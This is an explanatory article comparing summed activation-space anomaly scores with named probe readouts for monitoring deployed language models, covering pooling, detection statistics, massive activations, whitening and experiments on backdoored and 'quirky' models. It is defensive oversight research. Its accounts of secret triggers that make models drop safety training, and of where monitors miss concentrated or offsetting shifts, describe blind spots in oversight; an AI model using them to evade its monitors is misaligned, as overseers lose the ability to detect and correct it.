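# Monitoring deployed language models from their activations: one summed signal or named feature readouts

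## What are the two kinds of monitor, and what does each read?

An activation monitor checks the numbers a deployed language model computes internally while producing a reply. Oversight of deployed models more often relies on a second program, usually another language model, that checks the text of the user's request and the reply. Activation monitors come in two main designs. An aggregate monitor measures how strongly many regions of the model's internal space respond, adds up the measurements and raises an alarm when the total is unusually high. A monitor built on named readouts checks selected features separately, each with a name such as "deception" or "cyber attack" and its own alarm level.

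Operators have two reasons to monitor a model's internal states as well as its text. First, internal states can carry reasoning that does not appear in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports internal deliberation about leverage and manipulation in models whose output did not make it explicit. Second, *Activation Monitoring* compares small classifiers on internal states with classifiers on text and finds that their errors are uncorrelated, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

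### Activations and projection

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. This list encodes little more than the token's identity at the first layer, and after the last layer a single matrix multiplication turns it into scores for the next token. An activation, written *h* below, is the value of the residual stream at one position and one layer. In *Lingtai*, Chen (2026) records activations of 3,584 numbers each from a mid-sized coding model.

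Single entries of *h* rarely mean much. Monitors therefore work with directions, which are patterns across all the entries at once, and with subspaces, which are sets of directions. Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part of it that lies along those directions and discards the rest, much as the shadow of a leaning stick at noon keeps its reach across the floor and loses its height. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, use the standard recipe. They take directions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, each of length one and all at right angles, and stack them as the columns of a matrix *U*. The projection is then *Ph*, with *P* = *UU*ᵀ, and its squared length is a plain sum:

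‖*Ph*‖² = (*u*₁·*h*)² + … + (*u*ₖ·*h*)²

The dot product *u*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Fang and colleagues then divide by the squared length of *h*, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1 and keeps an activation from standing out merely because it is long.

### The two formulas

The aggregate score repeats this measurement for many subspaces and adds the results:

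*S*(*h*) = Σᵢ ‖*P*ᵢ*h*‖²

Here *P*ᵢ projects onto subspace *i*. The formula doesn't depend on what subspace *i* stands for. Squaring removes the sign, so a large movement backwards along a direction counts as much as an equally large one forwards. Chen computed a sum of this type over principal components (the directions along which a sample of activations varies most) because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

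A named readout keeps the sign and skips the addition across features:

*r*ᵢ(*h*) = *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ, with an alarm when *r*ᵢ(*h*) exceeds its own threshold *τ*ᵢ

The vector *w*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and *b*ᵢ is a constant that shifts the scale. The most common way to get both is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of a model's activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a study from OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat a logistic regression fitted to one layer's activations on labelled passages as the baseline for the field. Logistic regression converts *r*ᵢ into a probability that always rises with *r*ᵢ, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on *r*ᵢ.

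The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features out of a large learned dictionary: *h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any given token. Tillman and Mossing trained one with roughly half a million features, of which the 64 strongest stayed active at each token. That rule is awkward for a monitor, since whether one feature survives depends on all the others. For their probes they replaced it with a fixed cutoff, below which a feature's strength counts as zero. After the swap an operator can compute a single feature without the rest, and its reading has the form of *r*ᵢ. (Their cutoff was common to all features; a monitor of named readouts would set one for each.)

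The two scores can disagree, as a toy example shows. An activation has four entries, and the monitor watches the first three, each as a one-dimensional subspace. These subspaces are named "cyber attack", "deception" and "poetry". The fourth entry lies outside all three. Each named readout is the value of its entry and has a threshold of 5.

| State | Activation | Aggregate score | "cyber attack" | "deception" | "poetry" |
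|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2, 3, 1) | 36 + 4 + 9 = 49 | 6 (alarm) | 2 | 3 |
| B | (2, 3, 6, 5) | 4 + 9 + 36 = 49 | 2 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |
| C | (−6, 2, 3, 1) | 36 + 4 + 9 = 49 | −6 | 2 | 3 |

If ordinary traffic seldom goes above 40, the aggregate monitor raises the same alarm for A, B and C. With the named readings, an operator can investigate A and leave B alone, since it is presumably a sonnet. C is as far from normal as A, but only the aggregate monitor flags it, because nobody set an alarm for the negative end of the "cyber attack" direction.

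### From tokens to a whole exchange

Both formulas produce one number per token, but an operator has to decide about a whole exchange, which may run to thousands of tokens. Reducing many token scores to one is called pooling. The simplest rules take the mean or the maximum. A rule between these two computes a moving average, *E*ₜ = *α s*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*E*ₜ₋₁, where *s*ₜ is the score at token *t*, and takes the highest value of *E*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use *α* = 0.5 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

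If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token exchange score 8 and all others score 0, the mean is 0.08, which no threshold is likely to catch. The maximum is 8, and the moving average rises to almost 8. If only a single stray token scores 8, the maximum is still 8, so a monitor that uses the maximum can't distinguish the two cases, but the moving average reaches only 4.

The best rule varies between experiments. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules for spotting exchanges in which a model's answer could do serious harm. The mean and two kinds of weighted average, which take every token into account, did best. Using only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the maximum did nearly as well as the averages on medical text, perhaps because a few specific words there indicate the stakes. By contrast, Tillman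 and Mossing, using other data and another model, found that averaging the activations, after scaling each to the same length, did substantially worse than using the last one alone.

The rule also has to match how the direction was learned. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token lost accuracy in all six cases when the experimenters applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. On truthfulness, the loss reached 0.10 in AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Activations at earlier tokens can have a different average and spread from the last-token activations used to fit the direction.

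Some monitors learn the pooling too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the attention probe, in which a trained vector gives each token a weight and a linear classifier scores the weighted average. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies learned weights to windows of neighbouring tokens. Such weights are learned from labelled examples, so an aggregate monitor that uses no labels must pool with fixed rules.

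For a linear readout, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. This isn't true of the aggregate score, because it uses squared values. If one token is at +6 along a direction and the next is at −6, their average activation is 0, which scores 0, but the average of their scores is 36. An operator who wants the total to reflect both tokens needs to score each token before averaging.

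### Two meanings of "label"

Writers on this subject use "label" to mean both training labels and feature names. A training label marks an example, for instance as harmful or benign, so that someone can fit or test a monitor. A feature name is a description attached to a direction. A comparison in Chen's appendix shows that either can exist without the other. Probes usually need training labels and are named after the property those labels mark. SAEs don't need training labels, and people name their features afterwards.

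Chen's own system works in the opposite order, starting from the names. It extracts 161 short titles, such as "parser args add_argument", from a body of public Python code, feeds each title to the model and keeps the resulting activation as a reference point. The reading for each name is an activation's similarity to that point. Chen warns that the names are a reference system for human readers, not evidence that a coordinate responds to a single concept.

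Developers name SAE features in a separate step after training, as *DECODE* (2026) explains. Dictionaries of 100,000 to 10 million features are too large for people to inspect, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), so developers show a language model the texts on which a feature responds most strongly and ask it for a short description. That description is a guess, and it can be wrong even when the feature is a real direction in the monitored model's activations.

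An aggregate monitor needs neither kind of label to run, but it does need reference traffic, a sample of ordinary use that establishes its normal range. For a false positive rate of 1%, an operator computes the total for every exchange in the sample and sets the threshold so that 1% of the totals exceed it. This works if the sample is almost entirely harmless and later traffic resembles it. The sample can't be used to estimate recall, the share of real target cases that the monitor would flag, so someone must collect and label such cases to measure it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares detectors that need no labels, but it evaluates them by AUROC and recall at a 5% false positive rate, which both require labelled examples.

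Labels can also enter a method earlier than its name suggests. Tillman and Mossing tested a technique that finds its direction without labels, as the first principal component of differences between activations. The component's sign was arbitrary, so they had to use the training labels to decide which end meant "yes". *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) builds its reference from safe prompts alone and needs no harmful ones, but someone still has to label those prompts as safe.

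### Where the directions come from, and four designs

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* takes only the first principal component of those safe prompts and measures how far a new prompt's activation points away from it. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces. Their method rotates the space until activations have close neighbours within each subspace, on the assumption that a subspace holding one kind of information should show tight clusters. Summing an activation's squared length across all the subspaces would give a poor aggregate score, because by Pythagoras's theorem the total is the squared length of *h* however the space is divided. A useful total has to leave some subspaces out or weight them unequally.

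SAE features supply hundreds of thousands of directions, and a monitor can use them with or without their names. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses them without names, combining the strengths of the active features, how often each one fires on training data, and the SAE's reconstruction error into a single "energy score" to detect unfamiliar inputs. Directions can also come from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, from trained probes, or from the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, for example, assigns one direction to each token the model can produce.

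A monitor can use training labels or not and, independently, can sum its measurements or keep them separate, so there are four designs. *S*(*h*) over principal components is unlabelled and summed. So is *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores how abnormally the activation changes from each layer to the next and merges the scores. WeightWatch, from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025), is unlabelled but keeps its directions separate, each with its own normal range. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) is labelled and summed. It learns directions for a concept at several layers and combines them into one detector, and one of the Gemini probes likewise adds up several learned scores. A set of ordinary probes, such as those Tillman and Mossing trained for harassment and for violence, is labelled and separate.

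A labelled sum and *S*(*h*) both produce one number, but only the labelled sum is trained to track a particular concept. Training sets the weight and sign of each term so that the total follows that concept and can be named after it. An experiment that compares labelled probes with an unlabelled total changes both whether labels are used and whether the readings are kept separate. If the probes do better, the labels may explain more of the improvement than the separation does.

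## What information is lost when many subspaces are added into one number?

Very different sets of readings can produce the same aggregate score. If the score is the sum of squared readings from 100 one-dimensional subspaces, one reading of 7 with the rest at zero gives 49, and so do a hundred readings of 0.7. An operator can't tell from the score alone which subspaces moved or in which direction, and can miss a rise in one subspace if a fall in another offsets it.

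### Changes that leave the total the same

In the toy example above, a state with a high "cyber attack" reading and a state with a high "poetry" reading both scored 49. The total also stays the same if the operator picks a different set of perpendicular directions within the same space. For example, an activation that reads 3 and 4 along two perpendicular directions has a total of 9 + 16 = 25. Turning both directions by 45 degrees changes the readings to roughly 4.95 and 0.71, but their squares still add up to 25. A monitor can store the separate terms before adding them, for someone to check after an alarm. But the terms are informative only if the directions are, and the total can't help the operator choose between these sets of directions.

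Squaring discards the sign. Suppose one direction tracks refusal, and harmless traffic averages 0 along it. A model that refuses far more than usual gets the same score as one that refuses far less, although an operator worried about misuse cares mainly about a drop in refusals.

Changes that offset each other can leave a sum unchanged if it measures from zero. If two subspaces normally read 5 and 5, the sum of their squares is 50. If one rises to 7 and the other falls to 1, the sum is 49 + 1, which is still 50. Subtracting the normal averages first solves this, because the deviations are then +2 and −4 and the score is 20 instead of 0. But readings also vary at random from one exchange to the next, so a real change in one subspace can still be hidden in the total if the others happen to deviate less than usual.

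The total is least informative when the subspaces are orthogonal and together fill the whole activation space, because it then equals the squared length of *h*. Dividing the total by that squared length, as Fang and colleagues do for a single subspace, would give every activation a score of 1.

Length also has a limited effect on what the model computes next. In Llama and many other models, each layer has two blocks, and each block starts by rescaling its input to a fixed length (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). A block therefore produces the same output for *h* and 2*h*. Length matters only because the block adds its output to the original *h*, and a longer *h* changes proportionally less.

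### One large shift or many small ones

Readings vary at random, so a simple statistical model can show when a sum works well. Suppose a monitor takes 100 readings from each exchange. On harmless traffic, the readings are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A target case shifts the mean of some of them. Every monitor below has a false positive rate of 1%.

On harmless traffic, the sum of squares averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14.1, and exceeds 135.8 one time in a hundred. A shift of 3 standard deviations in one reading raises the average by only 3² = 9, which is well within the sum's normal variation. With a threshold of 135.8, the sum catches 4.8% of such cases. A named readout of the shifted reading catches 75% at the same 1% false-alarm rate, using a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations.

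The 75% detection rate assumes that somebody picked the right feature in advance. An operator who watches all 100 readouts separately has 100 chances of a false alarm per exchange, and must cut each readout's false positive rate to 0.01% to keep the overall rate at 1%. This raises every threshold to 3.72 and lowers the detection rate to 24%.

The result reverses if all 100 readings shift by 0.7. The average sum rises by 100 × 0.7² = 49, about three and a half standard deviations.

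| Monitor | Shift of 3 in one reading | Shift of 0.7 in all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 4.8% | 74% |
| One named readout, on a shifted reading | 75% | 5% |
| All 100 readouts, corrected thresholds | 24% | 12% |

These readouts raise an alarm only for upward shifts. If they also covered downward shifts, as the sum does, one readout would catch 66% of the large single shifts and all 100 together would catch 19%, both still far more than the sum catches.

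Training labels can help more than either arrangement. If the 0.7 shifts all have the same sign and an operator knows this from labelled examples, the operator can add up the readings without squaring them. That total moves by 70 against a standard deviation of 10, so the operator will almost never miss the change. The labelled sum loses this advantage over *S*(*h*) if half the shifts are negative and nobody knows which half.

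For the sum of squares, only the total squared shift matters. It therefore needs a shift of 7 standard deviations in a single reading to reach the same 74%, where the right named readout needs 3. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, give the general rule. If all one knows is that the squared shifts add up to at least some amount, the sum of squares has the best worst-case detection rate of any test. To detect one shifted reading among *p*, however, it needs a shift on the order of *p*^(1/4), while a test of the largest reading needs only about √(2 log *p*). (Testing the largest reading is the same as running all the separate tests with corrected thresholds.)

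The sum's disadvantage grows quickly with the number of readings. For the sum to catch a shift in a single reading three times in four, the shift must be 7 standard deviations with 100 readings and about 21 with 10,000. The corrected separate tests require only 4.4 and 5.4. The sum would do even worse with an SAE of half a million features, although SAE readings are mostly zero and so are far from the normal distribution that the theory assumes.

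The sum becomes a good choice once about √*p* of the *p* readings shift. With 10,000 readings, according to the theory of Arias-Castro and colleagues, the sum is close to optimal when 100 or more shift, and the largest reading is close to optimal when 10 or fewer do. These results hold in the limit of very large *p*, so the exact cut-offs are only a guide.

Between those cut-offs both methods fall short, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse an alternative proposed by the statistician John Tukey. Higher criticism counts how many readings pass a modest threshold and compares the count with what chance would produce. Tukey's example was a psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would give 12.5. Donoho and Jin try many thresholds and keep the largest excess. They prove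 that, as the number of readings grows without limit, this method succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even when we don't know how many readings moved or how far. They also prove that Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails when the shifts are both rare and moderate in size. The weakness therefore comes from adding up all the readings, whether as squares or as logarithms of p-values.

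Higher criticism may need more readings than a monitor has. In one case with a faint signal, Donoho and Jin calculate an expected excess of 1.6 at a million readings, while chance alone produces about 2.3. At ten billion readings, the expected excess is 2.3 and chance produces about 2.5. They also identify a range of shifts that a test can detect but not estimate, where an operator could know that something had changed but no set of named alarms could reliably show what.

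### Massive activations

Real activations differ from this model in ways that mostly make the sum perform worse. For example, real readings are correlated. If every pair of the 100 readings has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total nearly doubles, and the threshold of 135.8 gives a false positive rate of about 5% instead of 1%. Setting the threshold from reference traffic brings the rate back to 1%, but the higher threshold can lower recall.

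Unequal variances lower the sum's detection rate more. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of ten models on Wikipedia text, with a share of 97% in GPT-2. If one of the 100 readings in the worked example held 97% of the variance, its ordinary fluctuations would dominate the sum. The detection rate for a 0.7 shift in each of the other 99 would fall from 74% to about 1%, no better than the false positive rate.

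The cause is a handful of extremely large entries of *h*, called massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an entry as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Four of the roughly 40,000 entries they sampled from a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B were massive. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2, so its square adds as much to a raw sum as the squares of about 170 million median entries. By the magnitudes they list, the four massive entries make up more than 95% of the summed squares.

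Sun, Chen and colleagues then ran the model on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The massive entries always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was nearly constant, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, but an increase of one standard deviation in this entry still raises a raw sum of squares by more than 700,000.

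These entries carry very little information about the text. When the experimenters set them to zero in one layer, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the entries to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69% and the model predicted text as well as before. The model depends on their constant value but not on the variation around it, so a monitor of LLaMA2-7B can probably leave these entries out while losing little information.

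Results differ between models, so each one needs its own check. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the entries ruined Mistral-7B and the Llama 3.2 models but barely affected Phi-4, and one version of OLMo-2 had no massive activations. In Gemma 3, the entries were too large for a common 16-bit number format, whose limit is about 65,500. A monitor that squares entries in that format would overflow on any entry of 256 or more.

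Choosing another layer can help. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write the massive entries into the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network until one or a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, the entries appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62 of 64. The affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed ratios, which is why one principal component can hold so much of the variance. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward block. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports extremely long activation vectors at the first token in models of up to 120 billion parameters.

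The pooling rule also matters. In a model like LLaMA2-13B, where only the starting token has massive entries, a monitor that takes the maximum raw sum over all tokens will return that token's score for nearly every exchange, harmless or not. Skipping the first token works for some models. According to Delisle and Tan, it cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the component itself doesn't require knowing which tokens are affected.

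Summing the strengths of SAE features has the same problem. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on three models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations had directions partly aligned with the first principal component. A sum over feature strengths at such a token therefore mostly measures that component again. The usual quality score for SAEs, the share of total variance they account for, also makes this hard to see. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

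### Whitening and the Mahalanobis distance

The standard remedy for unequal variances and correlations is whitening. It subtracts the average activation *μ* of the reference traffic and divides the deviation along each principal component by the normal standard deviation of that component. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the reference traffic, *v*ⱼ its principal components and *λ*ⱼ their variances, the whitened activation is *w* = *C*^(−1/2)(*h* − *μ*), and its squared length is

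‖*w*‖² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) = Σⱼ (*v*ⱼ·(*h* − *μ*))² / *λ*ⱼ

The middle expression is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, given the cloud's shape. The right-hand expression is an aggregate score that weights each squared reading by how unusual it is. A deviation of 50 along a direction with a standard deviation of 50 adds 2,500 to a raw sum but only 1 to the whitened sum. A deviation of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to both. The unusual deviation therefore counts for more in the whitened sum, and the sum over a full set of orthogonal directions no longer reduces to the length of *h*.

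In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) apply this to conversations that break a company's rules for its chatbot. They generated 100 short examples for each of twelve categories of rule, and computed *μ* and *C* from the compliant examples in 80% of this data. So few examples can't determine the variance along thousands of directions, and the method keeps only the 15 with the most variance. It reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of up to 86.0%, while probes trained on the same examples reached at most 63.8%. The method still uses labelled violations to help choose the layer and the threshold.

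Keeping few directions also makes a sum more sensitive to a concentrated shift. In the worked example, summing 15 readings instead of 100 would raise the chance of detecting a shift of 3 in a single reading from 4.8% to about 20%, provided that the shifted reading is one of the 15.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should discard the low-variance directions. Whitening magnifies them, and *ReMaD* (2026), a study of how to recognise unfamiliar inputs, treats them as noise and drops them. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, find that in the image encoders they tested, the Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar inputs almost entirely through those directions. Both results can be true because the right choice depends on where the target cases differ from ordinary traffic, which reference traffic alone can't show. Low variance is also a poor guide to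 importance, since the concepts that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) links to multi-step reasoning account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes the full distance, a version limited to the top principal components, and a version for SAE features that treats them as independent. The last takes less computation because it needs only one variance per feature, but it doesn't correct for correlations between features.

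Even after full whitening, readings are uncorrelated but not independent, because their sizes still rise and fall together. Ahnouch and Elaachak compared whitened data from six image encoders with artificial Gaussian data that had the same average and covariance. The lengths of the real activations varied 5.9 to 7.6 times as much as those of the Gaussian data. They attribute this to a scale factor that varies by input and stretches or shrinks all the low-variance directions together. The distance ranked inputs well by how unusual they were, but alarm thresholds from the Gaussian formula were wrong by orders of magnitude.

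The effect may be smaller or larger in language models. An operator who sets the threshold from reference traffic doesn't need the formula, but the wider spread still lowers recall. In the worked example, if the total varied six times as much, shifting all 100 readings by 0.7 would move the total by little more than half a standard deviation.

Whitening also does not restore the sign of a shift, reveal which reading shifted, or make the sum good at detecting a shift in one reading. The 100 readings in the worked example already had equal variances and no correlations, and the sum still missed a shift of 3 standard deviations in one reading 95% of the time.

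## What have monitors without training labels detected in experiments?

Monitors without training labels have done best at catching behaviour that someone planted in a model by fine-tuning it, and much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. One monitor flagged every use of a secret trigger phrase in most of the models tested, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary exchanges. Few of these monitors compute a plain sum over subspaces, and the one with the best results keeps its directions separate.

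### Uncertainty and correctness

Chen's system, Lingtai, starts from named readings and ends with a single number. At each token it measures how closely the direction of the activation matches each of 161 reference points, the ones made from short titles of Python code. A reading *k*ᵢ is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the angle grows. Lingtai then takes the variance of the 161 readings:

*V* = ((*k*₁ − *k̄*)² + … + (*k*₁₆₁ − *k̄*)²) / 161

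Here *k̄* is the average reading at that token. Like *S*(*h*), *V* is a sum of squares, but its readings are measured from *k̄*, and they are similarities to overlapping reference points instead of projections onto subspaces.

Chen compared *V* with predictive entropy in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 50 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Predictive entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table gives the rank correlation of several signals with entropy across tokens, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

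| Signal (variance across…) | Correlation with entropy |
|---|---|
| All 3,584 entries of the activation | 0.384 |
| 161 named reference points (*V*) | 0.297 |
| 161 cluster centres | 0.102 |
| The top 161 principal components | 0.033 |
| 161 random reference points | 0.011 |

The best signal, the variance of all entries of *h*, uses no named features. This variance is the average of the squared entries minus the square of their average, so it is nearly the squared length of *h* divided by 3,584, and is the closest signal in the table to a plain total over the whole space. A sum of squares over principal components, which is exactly *S*(*h*), did poorly. When Chen recomputed the principal-component results this way, no correlation changed by more than 0.06, so the value for 161 components stays below 0.1. The choice of directions therefore greatly affects how well an unlabelled total performs.

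A signal that loosely follows entropy adds little by itself, because an operator can already compute entropy directly from the next-token probabilities. The relationship between *V* and entropy also changes with the task. On HumanEval, entropy rose steadily with *V*, and the top tenth of tokens by *V* had 7.1 times the average entropy of the bottom tenth. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the same model's entropy was high at both ends of *V*'s range, so an alarm on high values of *V* would miss the uncertain tokens at the low end.

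In a test with matched token positions, *V* predicted errors in code less well than prompt length did. An earlier analysis had given F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.84, but it compared the tokens at which failing programs departed from the reference solution with tokens from unmatched positions in passing programs. Because 84% of the failing programs departed at their first token, this partly compared early tokens with later ones. Chen repeated the analysis with matched positions on 163 programs from a smaller model, OpenCoder-1.5B. The AUROC was 0.604 just before the departure and 0.494, no better than guessing, at the departure itself. Prompt length alone gave 0.642.

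The names in Lingtai couldn't have helped anyone interpret these results, because *V*, like the totals in the previous section, doesn't depend on which reference point has which reading. The titles were still useful for fixing the directions before the monitor ran, and they produced much better reference points than random numbers did.

Keeping the 161 readings separate would preserve more information, though perhaps not about what their names describe. Chen used the full readings to recognise individual runs of OpenCoder-1.5B in an archive of 402. When about a quarter of a run's output tokens were replaced, the correct run still ranked first 74% to 77% of the time. A fresh run from the same prompt matched its archived counterpart in fewer than 9% of cases, so the readings identify a particular run much better than the task. The readings also rise and fall together. On MBPP, the effective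 number of active reference points was above 160 out of 161 for both certain and uncertain tokens, and some titles are near-duplicates ("parser args add_argument" and "args parser add_argument" have a cosine similarity of 0.98). Chen tested only *V* against correctness, so it is unknown whether any single direction would have tracked it.

### Faulty rules in "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection provides the fullest test of a true aggregate score. It records a model's internal states on trusted cases and flags later cases whose states look different, without interpreting the difference. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as well as they could when the prompt mentioned "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to apply a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentioned "Bob" or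 one of his 15 counterparts. The questions covered arithmetic, science, city populations, text sentiment and several other topics.

The detectors learned the normal range from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to identify the Bob-like cases among harder questions with names they had not seen. Someone had to confirm that the trusted examples were sound, but the detectors needed no examples of the faulty rule.

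One of the scores was the Mahalanobis distance, the whitened sum of squares from the previous section. Averaged over the tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its neighbours are, did slightly better at 0.846 and 0.762. The local outlier factor reached 0.850 on Mistral but only 0.730 on Llama when it was applied to estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer.

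Switching from raw activations to SAE features made almost no difference. On Llama, the version of the distance that treats features as independent scored 0.729, and counting the features that never fired on trusted data scored 0.737. Across tasks and layers, the count's results correlated at 0.99 with those of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. If so, an operator gains little by refining the formula for the summed signal.

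Performance varied far more between tasks than between formulas. On Llama, the average over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five kinds of arithmetic, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for the other five tasks. In three of those five, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the two sets of names differently, so the low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. It had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still averaged 0.49 and 0.53. On Mistral, they averaged 0.91 for populations and 0.49 for sentiment.

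On the science questions, the trusted sample didn't resemble later traffic. The right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy questions may therefore flag every hard one as unusual, whichever name appears. With Mistral, the detectors averaged 0.52 on this task. But they reached 0.91 on the population questions, where the shift was equally extreme, so such a shift doesn't always make a monitor fail.

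The detectors picked up the model's use of the unreliable rule, whether or not its answer was wrong. That rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the experimenters split the cases by whether "Alice" and "Bob" would agree. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. An operator using it to find wrong answers would therefore get many alarms on right ones. In an easier version of the test, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob. Adding more names lowered the Mahalanobis score for many tasks, which suggests that the detector was partly recognising the name.

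Detection also depended on the size of the shift, as the theory for sums predicts. For each task and layer, Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice-like and average Bob-like activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A difference confined to a small part of the activation space can easily fall below 0.01.

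EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, also described them in an earlier report. There, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, combined across layers, reached 0.871. Keeping only the top principal components lowered this to 0.796, so the discarded low-variance directions had been useful here. EleutherAI also warns that high accuracy on some tasks depended on settings that may be difficult to tune. This is a particular problem for an unlabelled monitor, since an operator with no labelled anomalies can't check which setting works.

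The quantum entropy score, which is computed from many new cases together, had the best average, reaching 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It whitens the new activations with the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to the directions along which they still vary more than trusted activations do. This places it between the Mahalanobis distance and a reading along one direction. But anomalies were common in the test data. If they made up one exchange in ten thousand, they would hardly affect the covariance of the new activations, and much of the score's advantage would probably disappear.

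Later work has moved from faulty rules to backdoors, where a secret trigger in the prompt makes the model drop its safety training. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) combines the Mahalanobis distance with three measures of how badly a compressed copy reproduces the model's internal states, one from principal components and two from small neural networks. All four learn from harmless data only. On backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the combination detected harmful cases with 96% accuracy. The test data were balanced between harmful and harmless cases, so an operator can't use this figure to predict the number of false alarms in traffic that is almost all harmless. The result also isn't evidence for the summed score alone, because it draws on four detectors and two kinds of internal state (activations and attention patterns).

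### Separate ranges for directions without names

WeightWatch, the system of Zhong and Raghunathan, needs neither training labels nor a sum. It gets its directions from a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix *W* by some amount Δ*W*, and a singular value decomposition splits this change into simple pieces, ordered by size. For an input *a* to that matrix, the change in output is

Δ*W a* = *σ*₁(*v*₁·*a*)*u*₁ + *σ*₂(*v*₂·*a*)*u*₂ + …, with *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …

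The largest changes therefore tend to lie along the first few directions *u*ᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan take the first 20 directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write into the residual stream. This gives 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

For each direction, the monitor computes the cosine similarity with the activation at every token and records the lowest and highest values in reference traffic. It raises an alarm if any similarity in a new exchange falls outside the range for its direction by more than a small margin. It then widens that range to include the new value, so a second exchange that is just as extreme will pass, and an operator has to act on the first alarm.

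Directions from the weights work better than principal components when the target is rare. In one backdoored model, principal components separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the sample included 313 harmful triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. A single direction from the weight change separated them cleanly, whether or not the request was harmful.

#### The false positive bound

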